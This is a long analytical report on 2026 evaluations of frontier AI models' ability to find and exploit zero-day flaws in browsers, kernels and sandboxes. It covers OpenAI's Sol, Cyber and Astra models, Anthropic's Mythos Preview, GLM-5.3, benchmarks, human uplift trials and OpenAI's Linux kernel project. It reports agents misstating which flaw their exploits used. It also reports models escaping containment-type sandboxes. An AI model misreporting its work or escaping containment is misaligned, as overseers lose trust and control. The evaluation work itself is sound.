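A wider search would produce more good leads and proportionally more dead ends. If the model instead misclassified only one worthless crash in 50 as promising, it would pursue about seven leads, and three would be good. Such an improvement would fit OpenAI's description of Sol as more efficient than GPT-5.5, though the company gives no figures.

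Success on constructed tests may depend on habits that are unhelpful in a campaign. OpenAI attributed GPT-5.5's high pass rate in simulated networks to its persistence at exploitation. Persistence helps when a designer has made sure that a route exists, but on a mistaken lead like the damaged picture, it only wastes more effort.

But judgement is probably only part of the bottleneck. On OpenAI's set of 20 known, recent V8 bugs, Sol's rate of code execution was only 5.5%, even though it didn't have to choose which bugs to pursue. OpenAI also describes turning crashes into primitives as part of the bottleneck, and that takes technical skill as well as judgement. An evaluator could separate the effects of judgement and technical skill by having an expert pick the best leads from a campaign and measuring how many more the model then exploits.

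### How much the missing exploit proves

A full exploit was probably possible where Sol failed, although VulnLMP does not guarantee a flaw. Sol found real bugs, and SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra later broke out of a browser sandbox in OpenAI's testing, so at least one model can exploit hardened software. Astra may not have faced the same version or set-up.

It is harder to judge how far Sol was from succeeding. In the cyber section of the July card, OpenAI does not state how many programs it tested, how many campaigns it ran, how much computing power they used or how human researchers would have done on the same targets.

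The number of programs matters because the Critical definition refers to "many" hardened systems. OpenAI mentions "browser targets" among other projects but has named only Chromium and Firefox. If nearly all the targets were browsers, the result would be weak evidence about operating systems or server software, which have different weaknesses and defences.

The number of campaigns limits how rare success must be. If n independent campaigns all fail, the highest success rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

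1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If every campaign fails, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 63% after three campaigns, 26% after ten and 3% after a hundred. After three failures, Sol could still succeed more than half the time, while a hundred failures would show that it rarely succeeds under the same conditions. Parallel lines of investigation within one campaign do not count as separate campaigns if they share notes and mistakes.

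"High test-time compute" could also describe very different budgets. In AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, performance was still improving at the limits of 50 million tokens per attempt on narrow tasks and 100 million on simulated networks. Sol might likewise have got further in VulnLMP with a larger budget. The result is reassuring if OpenAI spent more than almost any attacker could afford, but less so if its budget was modest, because a well-funded group could spend much more.

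In the card for the limited preview of GPT-5.6 in June, OpenAI called its test results a lower bound on what the models can do. In the August document, however, it described testing at maximum reasoning effort as a way to get an upper bound. Maximum effort may be the highest setting a user can select, but a better harness could still improve the results.

The lack of a human baseline also makes it hard to judge how poor Sol's result was. Project Zero needed eight person-weeks to turn one Pixel 9 flaw it had already found into an exploit. A human expert might well have spent several days on Chromium and produced a few primitives but no full chain. Sol could be as good as a skilled researcher over the same period and still fail the test. A fair comparison would require giving human teams the same targets and tools, and recording how far they got as well as whether they finished.

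OpenAI also writes that the campaigns were "supervised and redirected over time", but does not explain who or what supervised them. If people steered Sol away from bad leads, its primitives are weaker evidence of what it can do alone, and its failure to build a full chain is stronger evidence of its limits, because it fell short even with help. If another model or an automated part of the harness steered it, an attacker could copy the arrangement, and the primitives would count as the work of an autonomous system.

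The negative result covers only what Sol did "independently". OpenAI does not report whether a person working with Sol could have completed an exploit chain from the primitives it found. That omission doesn't matter for the Critical threshold, because its first clause requires exploits without human intervention. But OpenAI cautioned in its June announcement that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

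OpenAI states that Sol produced no "functional critical severity exploits" in "standard configurations". "Standard configurations" probably means the software's default settings, though it could mean the way OpenAI ran the model. If it means default settings, the result does not cover programs that some users and companies run with a protection switched off or a risky optional feature switched on. The word "critical" also narrows the claim. Under Chromium's severity scale, code execution inside a sandboxed renderer is only high severity. If OpenAI used a similar scale, Sol could have built such an exploit without contradicting the statement, though OpenAI does not report that it did.

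### An outside test with published counts

Irregular's benchmark FrontierCyber provides some of the numbers that are missing for VulnLMP. It tests whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in current software and hardware. As Irregular explains, the model isn't told where to look or how to attack, and has to reach a security objective that the evaluators can verify. The July card gives the number of challenges each model solved:

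| Difficulty | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 of 44 | 5 of 44 |
| Medium | 5 of 80 | 10 of 77 |
| Hard | 3 of 69 | 4 of 67 |
| Elite | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 |
| All | 11 of 205 | 19 of 197 |

Sol solved about 10% of the challenges and GPT-5.5 about 5%. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time, according to a rough calculation that treats the challenges as independent. Sol was probably better, but these counts are not strong evidence. Sol did no worse on medium challenges than on easy ones, so Irregular's difficulty labels may not match what is difficult for models.

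Neither model solved an Elite challenge, which is consistent with the lack of a full exploit chain in VulnLMP. But by the same formula as before, nine failures are also compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%.

Sol's successes included serious zero-days. One let users with read-only access to a widely used database system change and delete data. Another let a malicious app on a common mobile operating system read other apps' private data. Irregular noted that GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe of these. Even before Astra, models could sometimes exploit unknown flaws in real products, although Sol had not managed to build a full exploit chain against a browser.

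## Tests in which models built exploits from unknown flaws

Anthropic reported working exploits of unknown flaws on 7 April 2026, three months before OpenAI published its July results for Sol. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to. The results behind that claim include full exploits, exploits that researchers helped to strengthen, and bugs that the model could not exploit.

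### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

The researchers used a simple harness. They put a program and its source code in a container without internet access and started Claude Code with a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model first rated every file in the project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate agents then worked through the files from the highest-rated down, each taking a different one so that they would not all find the same flaw. A final agent reviewed each bug report and discarded problems that would affect hardly anyone.

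| Target | What Mythos Preview produced | Full exploit? | Human part after the first request |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD's file-sharing server | Complete control of the machine from the internet, without a login | Yes | None |
| Linux kernel, from a local account | Nearly a dozen chains of two to four flaws that gave full control | Yes | None reported |
| Web browsers | Primitives in several browsers, and in one case a chain from a web page to the kernel | Yes, in at least one case | Researchers helped to increase the severity |
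| Linux kernel, from the network | Many flaws that a remote attacker could trigger | No | None reported |
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | A way to crash machines remotely | No | None |
| FFmpeg, a library that decodes video | A write of a few bytes outside a buffer | No | None |
| A virtual machine monitor, which isolates customers of a cloud provider from one another | A write from a customer's machine into the host's memory | No | None |

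The FreeBSD exploit is the best-documented success. The flaw was 17 years old, and Mythos Preview found and exploited it after several hours of scanning hundreds of files. Carlini and colleagues describe all their zero-day exploits as attacks on systems with every defence switched on, but two defences that would normally have hindered this attack did not apply. The compiler had not placed a secret value next to the vulnerable buffer to detect overwriting, and FreeBSD does not randomise the location of its kernel. An independent security company later got the older Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw with human guidance, so Mythos Preview's advantage on this bug was that it could work alone.

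On Linux, where the defences did apply, the model had not turned any of the remotely triggerable flaws into an exploit after several thousand scans. It succeeded only from a local account, which gives an attacker many more ways to interact with the kernel. These exploits typically used one flaw to find the kernel's data in memory and another to change it.

The browser results are harder to interpret because the model did only part of the work alone. Mythos Preview found read and write primitives in several browsers and combined them without help. Anthropic's researchers then worked with the model to make the result more serious. In one case, they produced a page that could read another website's data. In another, they added a sandbox escape and a privilege escalation, completing a chain that gave the attacker write access to the operating system's kernel when someone opened the page. Carlini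 and colleagues do not explain how much of this chain came from the researchers, though elsewhere they list a browser sandbox escape among the exploits that the model wrote autonomously. The extent of human help matters for OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires exploits without human intervention, but it matters less to an attacker who is willing to work alongside the model.

Failed runs also cost money. Anthropic ran its harness on OpenBSD about a thousand times for just under $20,000. The run that found the remote crash cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws. The one Carlini and colleagues describe in detail had survived 16 years of review and automated testing, but they thought it would be difficult to exploit.

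In a regular internal test, Anthropic runs its models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash on a five-step scale. With one run per entry point, Mythos Preview reached the top step, full control over what the program does next, in ten fully patched targets. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and never went higher. Ten successes are about 0.14% of the entry points, but many of the other programs may have contained nothing to exploit. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is more useful than this rate because both models faced the same code.

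Anthropic also reports that engineers without formal security training asked the model to find remote code execution flaws overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. Most safety frameworks are concerned with this kind of uplift. But Anthropic does not say how many engineers tried this, whether any failed, or what they could have done with an older model.

#### What people outside Anthropic checked

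Professional security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's bug reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Anthropic sent them the bugs that looked most severe, so the agreement may not hold for the thousands of remaining reports. It asked them to check severity, not to reproduce full exploit chains.

Software maintainers provided a second check on only a small part of the findings. They had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities when Anthropic published its account. The FreeBSD flaw was public and had a CVE number, and the independent company's exploit confirms that an attacker could use it. The browser exploit chains were not yet public.

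Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for the findings it kept secret. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it is practically impossible to create a different file with the same hash. Anthropic promised to publish each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw, after which anyone could verify that the company already had the file in April. Until a file is published, its hash is no evidence that an exploit works. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could be empty.

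AISI tested Mythos Preview independently, but the results it published came from puzzles and simulated networks. These results support the claim that the model was unusually capable, but do not confirm any particular browser or kernel exploit.

### GPT-5.6-Cyber, August 2026

On 10 August, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol with further training to find zero-days, develop exploit chains and refuse fewer requests. OpenAI had used it to study V8, and it found two unknown flaws that an attacker could combine.

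One flaw was in V8's optimising compiler, which skipped a check when converting certain values to whole numbers. As a result, the compiler could wrongly treat a list position as valid and leave out the usual bounds check. A web page could then read and change memory inside V8's sandbox. The other flaw would let an attacker escape that sandbox and run code in the renderer.

OpenAI correctly calls the chain a sandbox escape, but the chain escapes only this inner barrier. The attacker's code is still inside Chrome's outer sandbox, so this is not the full chain that Sol had failed to build.

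OpenAI's researchers validated the findings and reported them to Google, which fixed the compiler flaw and assigned it CVE-2026-15903. The fix is good outside evidence that the model found a real and serious vulnerability, but it doesn't confirm that the whole exploit chain worked.

OpenAI also lists findings in products that it does not name. In a mobile operating system, the model found at least five flaws, including a chain that gave an untrusted app higher privileges. In a database, it found three critical flaws, including a way for a remote attacker to run code. OpenAI also reports more than 400 flaws in an operating system's kernel that "can lead to privilege escalation", but does not say how many the model turned into working exploits.

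OpenAI placed GPT-5.6-Cyber in the High category, below Critical. It said the model had improved on Sol in some tasks it had been trained for, but not by enough to be rated Critical. It did not say which part of the Critical definition the model failed to meet. The findings cover a browser engine, a phone, a database and a kernel, which may come close to the "many" systems in the definition. The model may still have fallen short in two ways. OpenAI reports no escape from the browser's outer sandbox, and its researchers may have guided the work. It wrote only that "we" used the model to investigate V8, and promised further evaluations in a later system card. Without knowing how much the researchers contributed, outsiders cannot tell how far below the Critical threshold the model was.

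Some of GPT-5.6-Cyber's improvement over Sol may come from refusing fewer requests. In an OpenAI test of advanced security requests, such as those for exploit chains, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% and Sol completed 1.5%. Even in a programme for approved defenders that removes the outer safeguards, Sol completed only 2.0%. Sol may therefore have had some of the skill needed to produce similar findings but refused to do the work.

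### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level. The strongest evidence came from laboratory tests in which OpenAI's own security experts watched Astra attack real products.

In OpenAI's tests of Astra, experts could supervise the model only for safety and to validate its results. They could not point it at a part of the program they knew well, share ideas or stop it from following dead ends, as specialists do in most AI-assisted vulnerability research. Astra therefore had to choose between leads by itself, the skill that OpenAI had identified as Sol's main weakness.

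Astra received a goal, the target's source code and builds, and common research tools such as debuggers. It ran in Codex, OpenAI's standard coding tool, at the Ultra reasoning setting. It had web access and could use up to 64 subagents, copies of the model that work on parts of a task in parallel.

#### The browser chain

According to OpenAI, Astra found several unknown flaws in a widely used browser and, after 29 hours, had built an exploit chain that ran code outside the sandbox. The exploit ran commands on the computer when the browser opened an HTML file. The experts then discovered that this build lacked some of the production version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official stable release, which it did after another 12 hours.

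The relevant figure for ordinary users is therefore 41 hours. Between the two stages, the experts noticed that the build was wrong. This was minor help, because an attacker would also have noticed when the exploit failed against a normal copy of the browser. Only the later success counts towards the Critical threshold, because Astra achieved it against the version people use.

Elapsed time is a poor measure of the effort. If all 64 subagents had worked for the full 41 hours, their work would have totaled 2,624 hours, or about 109 days. The true figure may be much lower, because OpenAI gives only the maximum number of subagents. The company did not publish the cost, so the number of attackers who could have afforded the same campaign is unknown.

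#### The kernel exploit

Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and built a working privilege escalation within 12 hours, going from a user without special rights to full control. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of 1 September that Astra had combined several flaws in this attack, but wrote in the system card two days later that it had used one. The outcome is the same either way, but an exploit that needs only one flaw is simpler than a chain and probably easier to make reliable.

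Unlike the browser chain, this attack requires the attacker to already have code running on the machine. OpenAI does not report that Astra combined the two, or that the browser and operating system were compatible.

#### How far two successes support the Critical rating

OpenAI mentions "several" long evaluations on real targets but describes only these two. The published account doesn't show whether Astra failed against other products or needed repeated attempts. The two successes show that Astra could sometimes build such exploits, but not that it could do so in "many" hardened systems, as the first clause of the Critical definition requires.

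OpenAI also relied on automated tests, including its set of recent V8 bugs. Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, contains 22 challenges based on the kinds of software that OpenAI uses as a first layer of containment. This software includes programs that run other code, programs that read files, and proxies that control outgoing network traffic. All but one of the vulnerabilities were zero-days. The model had to retrieve a hidden flag to prove success.

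| Sandbox Bench challenges solved | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that run other code | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| File readers | 0 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Network proxies | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| All | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

If the two models were equally good and the challenges were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The results are direct evidence that Astra could exploit unknown flaws across a range of software. But each of these programs was only one layer of protection. OpenAI notes that it runs its own software of this kind inside containers, operating systems and hardened virtual machines. The case for Critical therefore combines Astra's success against many single layers of protection with its deeper success against two complete, hardened products.

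OpenAI retired VulnLMP, the multi-day test it had used for Sol, and replaced it with the automated benchmarks and the expert-led assessments. It reports no VulnLMP result for Astra, so readers can only infer from other tests how Astra would have done under the conditions in which Sol failed.

OpenAI disclosed the flaws to the maintainers, along with reports and patches that Astra wrote. It withheld the product names and technical details because many systems might still be vulnerable. This is sensible, but it means the account of both exploits relies on OpenAI's own experts.

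### FrontierCyber: an outside test on current products

Irregular's benchmark FrontierCyber is one of the few published tests that put Sol and Astra against the same real products outside OpenAI. According to Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, each challenge has three fixed parts:

- an environment, such as a phone, a router, a database or a browser
- an objective, such as reading a protected file or running code
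- a configuration, which sets the model's starting position, tools, information and budget.

Irregular does not plant a flaw in the product. In one challenge, the model might start with control of an app that has no special permissions and have to obtain a file from the phone's download folder. In another, the model can attack only through an incoming text message. Irregular hides a flag or a unique value that the model can obtain only by achieving the objective, which lets Irregular verify a solution without knowing the method in advance.

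The designers also record partial progress. For example, they may install an app with an unusual name on a phone and ask the model to attack through the browser, which should not be able to see what other apps are installed. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a way past that restriction, even if it never reaches the objective.

Some challenges use an old software version with a known vulnerability, because Irregular also wants to test exploitation, so not every success involves an unknown flaw. Some flaws are also hard to classify as known or unknown. In one of Sol's runs, the developers of a sandboxed runtime had published a fix 55 minutes before the evaluation began. Irregular found that Sol noticed the fix, worked out which flaw it repaired and escaped the sandbox within five hours of the fix's publication. Users could not install a release with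 the fix until four days later.

#### Astra's results by difficulty

Irregular predicts the difficulty of each challenge before any model attempts it. It bases the prediction on factors such as how carefully experts have already examined the software and how many flaws an attacker would probably need to combine. When Irregular tested Astra, it also reported new results for Sol on the same updated set of 226 challenges.

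| Predicted difficulty | Sol, July set | Sol, September set | Astra, September set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 11% | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 13% | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 6% | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 9 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All | 19 of 197 (10%) | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

Astra solved 38% of the challenges in the newer set, about two and a half times Sol's 15%. Comparing Astra's score with Sol's 10% on the original set would make the difference look like a factor of four. Irregular warns against such comparisons because products receive updates, exploit techniques become public, and the set of challenges changes. Sol's rise from 10% to 15% does not necessarily mean the newer set was easier for it, since chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 9% of the time.

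The difficulty labels only roughly predict how well models do. Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra solved a larger share of the Hard ones than of the Medium ones. The Elite label matches the results better, since neither model has solved an Elite challenge. But Astra made only seven attempts, so its true success rate on challenges like these could be as high as 35% at the 95% confidence level.

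Irregular describes several of Astra's successes. In a widely used open-source database, the model found a memory flaw and used it to run code with the database server's privileges. The exploit worked against several versions, including the latest. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them. In a common browser, it exploited the JavaScript engine to run code in the affected process, but the browser's sandbox was switched off.

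#### Why Irregular saw no success against hardened targets

Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In the same month, OpenAI reported that Astra had broken a hardened browser and a hardened kernel, which does not necessarily contradict Irregular's conclusion.

OpenAI gave Astra web access, while Irregular reported testing it without access to the public internet. OpenAI also allowed up to 64 subagents and a 41-hour campaign. Irregular has not published the budget for individual challenges, and a shorter run might have ended before Astra could complete a long exploit chain. The targets may also have differed. Some FrontierCyber challenges require a model to start from a text message and keep its access to the phone after a restart, which is harder than running code once.

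The discrepancy between OpenAI's and Irregular's results still weakens the evidence that Astra can defeat "many" hardened systems. If it could do so reliably under ordinary conditions, Irregular would probably have seen at least one success. OpenAI's successes may have depended on extensive computing power, favourable targets or several attempts.

### GLM-5.3, an open-weight model

By the end of September, Anthropic was reporting similar abilities in GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone could download. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it and concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that, like Mythos Preview, it was strong at building complete exploits autonomously.

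The evidence from unknown flaws is less clear about autonomy. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes a session in which GLM-5.3, working with Anthropic's researchers, found several vulnerabilities in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit. The exploit let a malicious web page read any file on the visitor's computer. This goes further than the V8 chain OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which stayed inside the browser's outer sandbox. But Kumari does not name the browser, and a less protected one would be an easier target. It is also unclear how much the researchers steered the model.

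In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined a recently disclosed Chrome flaw with another known one. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40. Both flaws were public, so the test is evidence about n-day exploitation, but it is one of the few published cases with a figure for human effort.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had restricted its own model, so it had an interest in showing that GLM-5.3 was dangerous. Its view has some outside support. Fasano and colleagues note that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, published a separate assessment on 17 September that also ranked GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities highly among open-weight models. Before GLM-5.3 was released, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the earlier GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months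 behind closed models of similar ability. Mythos Preview appeared in April and GLM-5.3 in August, which fits that estimate.

Zhipu's own results suggest that GLM-5.3 was relatively better at finding bugs than at exploiting them. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of vulnerability detection, compared with 83.6% for Sol. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, well below the 78.0% scored by Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.

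### What changed between Sol and Astra

In July, Sol failed to build a full exploit chain against hardened software. Less than two months later, OpenAI reported that Astra had succeeded. Several things besides the model had changed, so the new model may not be the only reason for the success.

| | Sol in VulnLMP | Astra in the expert-led tests |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | A special harness with parallel investigations and a verifier | Standard Codex with up to 64 subagents and web access |
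| Computing power | "High", with no amount given | Ultra setting, with no amount given |
| Human direction | "Supervised and redirected over time", by an unnamed person or system | Experts supervised only for safety and validation |
| Targets | Chromium, Firefox and other projects | Targets including an unnamed browser and an unnamed kernel |
| Best reported result | Controlled exploit primitives | A full browser chain and a kernel privilege escalation |

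Expert direction is the easiest explanation to reject. If OpenAI's experts followed the rules, they gave Astra no ideas about where to look or how to proceed, and Sol probably had at least as much guidance. The only correction Astra received, about the browser build, came after it had produced a working exploit chain.

The tests that gave both models the same targets provide strong evidence that the model itself improved. On FrontierCyber, Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34. On Sandbox Bench, where nearly all the flaws were unknown, the result was 10 to 1. OpenAI also ran SRE-Bench, a new test of reverse engineering. Its programs were privately written, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. Astra fully solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for Sol, and used about a quarter as many tokens.

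A better harness is also unlikely to explain the general improvement. In July, Irregular reported Sol's success rate with whichever harness worked best. If it did the same in September, an unsuitable harness alone does not explain Sol's lower score. But this reasoning applies only to FrontierCyber, where neither model defeated a fully hardened target. Sol might still have built the browser chain if it had been given Astra's subagents, web access and computing power.

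The harness's effect may also depend on the model. Lee and Brumley's coaching, for example, helped one model and hindered another. Sixty-four subagents could likewise be very useful to a model that identifies good leads, but of little use to one that sends them all after worthless crashes. If so, no fixed share of the success could be credited to the harness.

Astra may also have had an easier browser target. Chromium and Firefox change constantly, and OpenAI has not said whether Astra attacked one of them or another browser. OpenAI has published no comparable attempt by Sol on the kernel, so Astra's success there is not by itself evidence of an improvement.

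GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was built on Sol, found the two V8 flaws and a privilege-escalation chain on a phone only a month after OpenAI published Sol's results. Further training, fewer refusals and an unknown amount of human help were enough to produce results that OpenAI had not reported for Sol. Sol may therefore have been closer to a full chain than the July verdict suggested.

The most direct way to separate these explanations would be to run Sol in Astra's set-up, against the same browser and kernel builds and with the same budget. If Sol failed repeatedly where Astra succeeded, the new model would be the most likely cause. Running Astra in the old VulnLMP harness would then show how much it depended on Codex and its subagents. OpenAI has reported neither experiment.

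## Evidence from use outside evaluations

Most of the tests described so far measure what a model can do alone or with help from its developer's experts. Real attackers range from novices who would rely on the model for everything to specialists who would use it for one part of the job. Researchers have measured how much models help people in controlled trials, but only with models from 2025 or earlier. For newer models, the evidence consists of individual cases, a large project in which OpenAI searched the Linux kernel, and counts of how many published flaws attackers have used.

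### Trials with people

AISI commissioned the largest of these trials from RAND, a non-profit research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave half of them, chosen at random, access to AI tools, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three complete attack chains, which required moving through networks, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

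AI access mostly made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for people with a technical background. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

If 20% of people complete a chain without AI, a trial of this size, with 78 people in each group, has an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of about 20 percentage points and will often miss a smaller one. The comparison among novices involved even fewer people, so even a true gain of 18 points might not have reached statistical significance. On the harder chains, counting completions could not detect partial help at all.

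Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seems to have given people basic skills or the motivation to carry on, rather than helping equally at every stage. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not significant either. Comparing only people who finished may also understate the speedup, because weaker participants who finished slowly with AI's help could lower the average speed of the group with AI.

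Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up messages. An attacker with an unrestricted model might therefore have gained more.

RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using the newer Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, without human participants (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, while people in the earlier trial had eight hours. The total cost was less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no real cyber knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

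The retest used newer models than the trial, and an agent did the work itself, whereas in the trial a chatbot only advised a person. The retest can't separate the effects of these two changes, and it doesn't show how many novices could install and manage the agent. At least one model also benefited from progress another model had left on the target. Still, the retest makes the trial a poor guide to what a novice could do in 2026, at least against systems without active defenders.

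EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) describes a smaller trial in which 48 participants, half of them experts and half novices, reverse engineered programs without their source code. Each participant solved one challenge with an AI assistant and another without. With AI, novices came to understand the program about 98% faster and reached the experts' speed, while the experts showed no significant gain.

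The experts recognised standard algorithms up to two or three times faster with AI, but lost time elsewhere. In about a fifth of all sessions, participants pursued a false idea from the assistant, such as a buffer overflow that did not exist, and took up to twice as long as a result. Vulnerability identification was the only assistant feature associated with worse understanding. People may have used it more when they were already stuck, so it was not necessarily the cause. But bad leads also limited Sol in its campaigns, and an assistant that produces them can waste as much of a skilled person's time as it saves.

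This trial is also dated. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models working alone on the same two challenges, scored on the same seven-point scale. Three of them, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, did well enough on both challenges to rule out trailing the best human participants by more than one point. An expert working with one of these models might now gain more than the experts in the original trial did, or might add little to what the model can do alone. Nobody has repeated the trial with people to find out, and both challenges used small programs.

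*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, tested 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at eight simple offensive tasks, each divided into steps. Those who received code written by mid-2025 models completed 0.88 more steps on average than those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which compared the effects task by task, also found a positive effect, but it was not significant. The weaker participants gained most, as in the other two trials. Completing more steps does not necessarily mean completing an attack, and the researchers had chosen tasks they considered feasible for beginners.

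A hacking contest provides a much larger comparison, but it was not randomised. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight competed against 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high overall but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5% of teams, and the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team. Teams chose whether to use AI, and people who can set up an agent for a contest may be more skilled or more committed than the average entrant, which would inflate the overall ratio.

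None of these trials tested Mythos Preview, Sol or Astra. AISI's Zero Energy test covered Sol and Astra, but Help Net Security notes that the test did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. AISI thought a person steering the agent could improve the results.

### A reporter's plugin flaw and a Chrome exploit

Greg Otto, a reporter for the security news site CyberScoop, is not a programmer and had never looked for a vulnerability. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how he found one in six hours with two free AI models. One of them, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, helped him choose a target that was neither abandoned nor as heavily examined as Linux. It suggested plugins for the website software WordPress, particularly those that manage files, and he chose one that more than 40,000 sites use.

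The flaw was a cross-site request forgery, which lets an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes to the site. Otto reported it to a third party, which validated it within 24 hours, and it received a CVE number. Such a flaw involves no memory corruption, exploit primitives or sandbox, so the case shows little about vulnerability research on browsers or kernels. Otto doubted that the bug would ever become a major threat.

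A person with his background would almost certainly have found nothing in six hours without the models, so the uplift for him was large. The success rate among other beginners is unknown, because those who fail rarely publish an article about it. He also had the advantages of covering the security industry, choosing a sensible target and knowing where to send the report.

Professionals have also used AI to find flaws they had missed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used AI models and an open-source agent framework to find four zero-days in OpenNDS, software that manages guest access to Wi-Fi networks. Forescout's staff had already examined the code containing one of them by hand and seen nothing wrong. This case is more informative than most success stories because it includes a rough comparison with human work, though Forescout sells security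 products and chose which case to publicise.

In a harder case from July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron asked GPT-5.6 Sol, at its Medium and Ultra settings, and xAI's Grok 4.5 to study published fixes for flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. ThreatCluster's *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra Constructs Chrome Exploit Chain* (2026) reports that Sol Ultra built a working exploit for a specific version of Chrome and used it to open Calculator on a Mac, a traditional, harmless way to show that an attacker's code has run.

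The word "chain" in that headline can mislead. ThreatCluster describes only a renderer exploit. It mentions no flaw that would let the attacker escape the browser's sandbox, which is ordinarily necessary to open another program. The researchers may have weakened or disabled the sandbox for the demonstration. The result is therefore compatible with Sol's failure to build a full chain alone.

Like any n-day attacker, Sol could skip most of the search for bugs because the fixes were public. Hacktron's exploit shows that Sol could, at least once, turn such fixes into code execution on a real browser. Sol rarely managed this on OpenAI's set of recent V8 bugs, so an attacker should expect many failed attempts for each success. But an attacker can choose the most promising of many fixes and needs only one working exploit.

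### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI published the results of a much larger project. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how the company set groups of AI agents to work on the latest Linux kernel in mid-October, using a model it had not yet released. The exploits had to work on a common desktop version of Linux with its standard protections switched on. The project had five stages:

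1. Agents selected the parts of the kernel that matter for security and that a user with few rights can reach, about 7% of more than 40 million lines. Other agents audited these parts and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
2. A further group tried to trigger each flaw in an isolated virtual machine. It reproduced 1,724 of them, or 74.7%, in 30 hours.
3. Agents tried to exploit the most promising flaws. They produced 291 proofs of concept that leaked information and 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user root access, meaning full control of the machine.
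4. Agents wrote a patch for each flaw behind a root exploit.
5. Human researchers reviewed every exploit, patch and proposed severity rating before OpenAI sent anything to the kernel's maintainers.

Many of the 1,169 root exploits used the same flaws, so OpenAI counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities. All 948 are local privilege escalations. As Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) points out, they do not by themselves let anyone into a machine from the internet.

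The agents' reports were not fully reliable. In an early run, they claimed 200 successful root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of these had used a different zero-day from the assigned one, as models also did in ExploitGym. Patching the assigned flaw would not have stopped those 20 exploits. OpenAI then added an independent check that each exploit used the intended flaw.

#### Cost per exploit

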